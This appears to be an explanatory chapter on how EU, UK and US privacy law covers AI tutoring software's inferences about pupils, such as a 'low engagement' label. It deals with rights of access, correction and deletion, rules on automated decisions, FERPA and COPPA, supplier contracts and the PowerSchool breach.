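### When is an inference personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in an AI system regardless of the AI Act's rules for that system. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Both versions define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a judgement by the Court of Justice shows how broadly that definition applies.

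Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. The examining body refused, arguing that the script wasn't personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in its *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, and that in principle he had a right to see them. EU Law Analysis (2017), a legal blog, explains that the comments counted because they were an opinion about his abilities and affected him.

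The case came under an older directive, but the journal article *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* links it to the same definition in the GDPR. The inference "has not mastered adding fractions" is very close to an examiner's comment, except that software made it. A learner model stored under a child's name is very probably personal data. A class total such as "nine of 28 pupils are stuck" usually isn't, as long as nobody can work out who the nine are.

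### Access, correction and deletion

Under the GDPR, the girl has a right to a copy of the data about her, normally within a month. A parent can usually use this right on her behalf while she is too young to do so herself. The right covers data that never appears on the dashboard, including the stored estimate and the alerts sent to her teacher.

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets schools withhold what a candidate wrote in an exam, and it defines "exam" broadly enough to include some assessed work. A school might therefore have to disclose a label but argue that it can withhold the answers it was based on. That argument seems weak for practice problems, and a school that used it would be withholding what a parent needs to check the label.

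The right to correction is narrower than many parents would expect. The Court said Nowak couldn't use it to change his wrong answers, because the purpose of collecting them was to find out what he knew at the time. He could have corrected a mix-up, such as someone else's script being filed under his name. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak* adds that answers don't become inaccurate when the person later learns more.

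The girl's four wrong answers from Friday are still accurate records of what she typed, even after her weekend of practice, and the entry "estimated mastery on Friday: 0.11" is still accurate too. But the undated entry "has not mastered adding fractions" is a claim about her current ability, so by Monday it is false. Dating inferences therefore makes them more accurate and easier for a school to defend.

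If the school won't change an opinion, the GDPR lets a person complete incomplete data by adding their own statement. The girl could add that she was working on paper. The law doesn't specify whether the software must take her statement into account when it chooses her next task, so the old estimate might keep affecting her work even after she adds it.

A pupil can ask her school to delete data that it no longer needs or has no lawful reason to keep. State schools can often refuse while they need the data for their public duties, which is a good reason to keep a final grade but a poor reason to keep a guess about her mood from two years ago.

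### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are lawful only with explicit consent, where a contract requires them, or where a law with suitable safeguards allows them. The regulation's introductory text says they shouldn't concern a child. Choosing a child's next fractions problem is too minor to count as significant. Refusing her a school place would count, and moving her to a lower maths group might, if it limits the exams she can take later.

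A token human check doesn't avoid the restriction. Under EU regulators' guidance, the person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a placement score that a school nearly always follows might count as the decision, even if a teacher taps "accept" each time.

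The UK changed its rule on solely automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rule took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging this, a school must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

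The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. A UK organisation can now generally make significant decisions by computer if it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. UK law is now clearer about what a human check is, but it often lets a school wait until someone asks for one. This is a weak safeguard for a child whose parents don't know that software made the decision.

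### What American law covers

The main American law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which applies to schools that receive money from the U.S. Department of Education. It covers *education records*, which are records directly related to a student and maintained by a school or someone acting for it.

The law doesn't mention inferences, but a label stored for the school under a child's name fits the definition of an education record well, even if it is on a supplier's server. A label might not fit the definition if the system deletes it at the end of the lesson. In 2002, the Supreme Court held in *Owasso v. Falvo* that papers pupils had marked for one another weren't yet education records, because "maintain" suggests keeping something in a file or a secure database. A system that discards its inferences quickly would hold less about the child but also give her parents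 less to inspect.

A school can show education records without parental consent to officials who have a "legitimate educational interest". The school defines this phrase in a yearly notice to parents, and usually says that staff must need the record to do their job. The girl's maths teacher would qualify to see her fractions estimate. Her history teacher probably wouldn't, unless the school had written a very loose definition. A supplier can count as a school official if it does work that staff would otherwise do, the school directly controls how the supplier uses the records, and the supplier doesn't pass them on without permission.

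Schools must let parents inspect their child's education records within 45 days of a request, and this right passes to the student at 18. Parents can also ask the school to amend a record that is inaccurate, misleading or a breach of privacy. If the school refuses, they can have a hearing. If they lose, they can add a statement, which the school must keep with the record and include whenever it discloses the disputed part.

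As with Nowak's exam, this process has a limit. The Department of Education has long held that parents can use it to correct a wrongly recorded grade, but not to argue that the child deserved a better one. A school might say that "low engagement" is likewise a judgment that parents can't challenge this way. Parents would do better to argue that the label is misleading because it presents five short replies as a fact about their daughter. It is unclear which argument would win.

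FERPA exempts a teacher's private notes if the teacher alone keeps them as a memory aid and shows them to nobody except a temporary substitute. An AI inference in a supplier's system almost certainly doesn't qualify, even if only one teacher opens it, because the supplier holds it and the teacher didn't write it. A reminder in the teacher's own notebook that "the engagement score is wrong about her" would qualify. But if the teacher types the same words into the dashboard's override box, they probably become part of an education record that the parents can read.

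Parents can't sue a school for violating FERPA, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the law doesn't give them that right. They can complain to the Department of Education.

### Children under 13, and the states

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies that collect personal information online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They must now have a written policy on how long they keep children's data, and can't keep it indefinitely. They also need separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to others for training AI.

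Schools can give COPPA consent in place of parents when a company uses the data only for education. The Commission considered writing this into the rule but left it as guidance. It also declined to list inferences as a separate type of personal information, because the law covers information collected *from* a child. An inference is still covered if a company combines it with the child's name or another identifier, so a 12-year-old's learner model would normally be covered.

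None of this requires anyone to check an inference. Some states have gone further, but their rules are narrow. A 2025 law in Nevada bars public schools from using AI to do the work of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker when it concerns pupils' mental health. The law reserves this work for people rather than requiring them to review what AI does.

California's privacy regulator has written perhaps the clearest American definition of human involvement in automated decisions. Under regulations it adopted in 2025, human involvement means that the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover significant decisions, including some about education, and businesses that already automate such decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The rules don't apply to public schools,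 but a district could copy the three conditions into its own policy.

### Who controls the data?

Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to use personal data is its *controller* and carries most of the legal responsibility. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. The school is normally the controller of the girl's learner model, and the supplier is the processor. But if the supplier decides to use her chats to train a model for its other customers, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful basis. FERPA's requirement of "direct control" raises a similar question about who actually decides how the data is used.

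In practice, a school controls pupils' data mainly through its contract with the supplier. For AI tools, the contract should specify whether the supplier can train models on pupils' work, and whether "data" includes the tool's inferences as well as pupils' answers. It should set a deletion date that also applies to backups and to data held by subcontractors. The school also needs to be able to export the log of overrides before it leaves the supplier, or it will lose the evidence of how it corrected past mistakes.

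Contracts and permissions protect children's data only as well as they are enforced. FERPA requires schools to use reasonable methods to keep staff out of records they have no need to see, but it accepts a written policy instead of technical barriers if the policy works. It also doesn't require schools to record each time authorised staff open a file. The AI Act's logs mainly record what the system did. A school that wants to know who read the girl's chat will usually have to ask the supplier for an *audit log* of every viewing and have someone check it.

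In December 2024, an attacker used a compromised login to enter a customer-support portal at PowerSchool, which stores school records for tens of millions of students, mostly in North America. The portal didn't require a second form of identification, such as a code sent to a phone. The attacker copied names, addresses and dates of birth, and in some districts Social Security numbers and medical information, and claimed to have data on more than 62 million students. PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for a promise to delete the data, but several school districts received extortion demands in May 2025.

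Careful permissions inside each school would not have stopped this breach, because the support login reached many schools' records at once. Storing less data would have reduced the damage. Some of the records stolen in Toronto dated back to 1985, so the breach affected middle-aged adults. Most of the stolen data was ordinary school records, not AI inferences. But a central store of AI labels such as "low engagement" or "frustrated" would be exposed in the same way, and people can't change a childhood profile after a leak the way they can change a password.

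Suppliers have begun to offer stronger terms. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that in September 2026 Microsoft accepted ten principles written by the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union. School districts can add the principles to their existing contracts. The principles ban the use of students' or teachers' data to train AI models, as well as companion-style chatbots designed to create emotional attachment. Microsoft must give notice of a data breach within 72 hours, and a district can end the contract and seek damages if the company breaks the terms. Anthropic has since adopted the same standards.

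This is more useful than a general statement of values because a district that signs can enforce it. But it protects only the districts that add it, and by early December about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that didn't properly address the effects on children's wellbeing and learning. The privacy lawyer Amelia Vance says they are far from the first such effort led by industry. The terms Keierleber describes cover what the company does with data, but not whether a claim about a child is right or who can correct it.

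Microsoft presents the standards as a stopgap until lawmakers act. A district's power to negotiate also depends on how easily it could do without the supplier. Google, the leading supplier of education technology in American schools, said that a district could opt out of its AI features only by giving up Google's search engine too. In response, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

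### One label in three jurisdictions

Suppose the girl's father learns that her teacher's dashboard labels her "low engagement" because she typed five short replies to her chatbot while working on paper. He asks the school to show him the label and correct it.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose right is it? | The girl's; he can usually act for her | The same | His, until she is 18 |
| Can he see the label? | Yes, as personal data | Yes, as personal data | Yes, if the school or supplier has kept it |
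| Usual time limit | One month | One month | 45 days |
| Can he see the five replies? | Yes | Probably, unless the school successfully treats them as exam answers | Yes, if they are part of her records |
| Can he have it changed? | If it is inaccurate; otherwise she can add a statement | The same | If it is inaccurate or misleading; otherwise he can add a statement after a hearing |
| Can he have it deleted? | If the school no longer needs it or has no lawful reason to keep it | The same | FERPA gives no general right to deletion |
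| Where can he complain? | The data protection authority or a court | The data protection regulator or a court | The Department of Education |

He should ask for the replies and the chatbot's questions along with the label. If the supplier attached another pupil's chat to her name, the law in almost any jurisdiction would require the school to correct the error. If the chat is hers, the dispute is about what five short replies mean, and the legal case for a correction is weaker. He could then ask for narrower wording, such as "five short replies in one chat", which is accurate and would probably satisfy both sides.

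In all three places, a sensible teacher could settle this in five minutes by asking the girl and changing the label. The legal process matters mostly when the school refuses or the supplier's software can't make the change. Before a parent asks, a school should find out whether the software it is buying allows such changes.

The AI Act would add little here. Under the Commission's draft, a dashboard that tracks engagement for teachers isn't high-risk. If the school counted engagement towards her grade, the system would probably be high-risk, and from December 2027 the school would need a trained person to oversee it. Her father might then have a right to an explanation, if the grade affected her seriously enough.

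### When is a nominal check enough?

Imagine a teacher who approves every recommendation without reading it. Whether the school has broken a rule depends on what the recommendation was for:

| Rule | Does the teacher's tap satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, for a tutor that chooses practice problems | Yes, because the Act requires no check |
| AI Act, for a high-risk placement tool | No, if the teacher lacks the training, authority or support to do more |
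| EU GDPR, for a significant decision | No; the decision is still legally automated |
| UK GDPR, for a significant decision | No, but the school can often automate the decision if it offers a real review afterwards |
| FERPA and COPPA | Yes, because neither requires a check of the inference |
| California's regulations, where they apply | No; the reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information |

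The law therefore requires the least oversight in the situations where classroom software makes most of its inferences. This is reasonable for the choice of a single practice problem. But a hundred easy problems in a row can hold a child back as much as a formal move to a lower group, even though choosing any one of them would not count as a significant decision.

For high-risk systems, a school will also need to show that its overseer can do the job in practice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations often assume an organisational chart is enough to show this. A better test is whether the teacher has time to look at the evidence, which can take hours for 170 pupils. Article 26 requires "necessary support" without defining it, but a school that gives its overseer no time would struggle to argue that it has provided any support.
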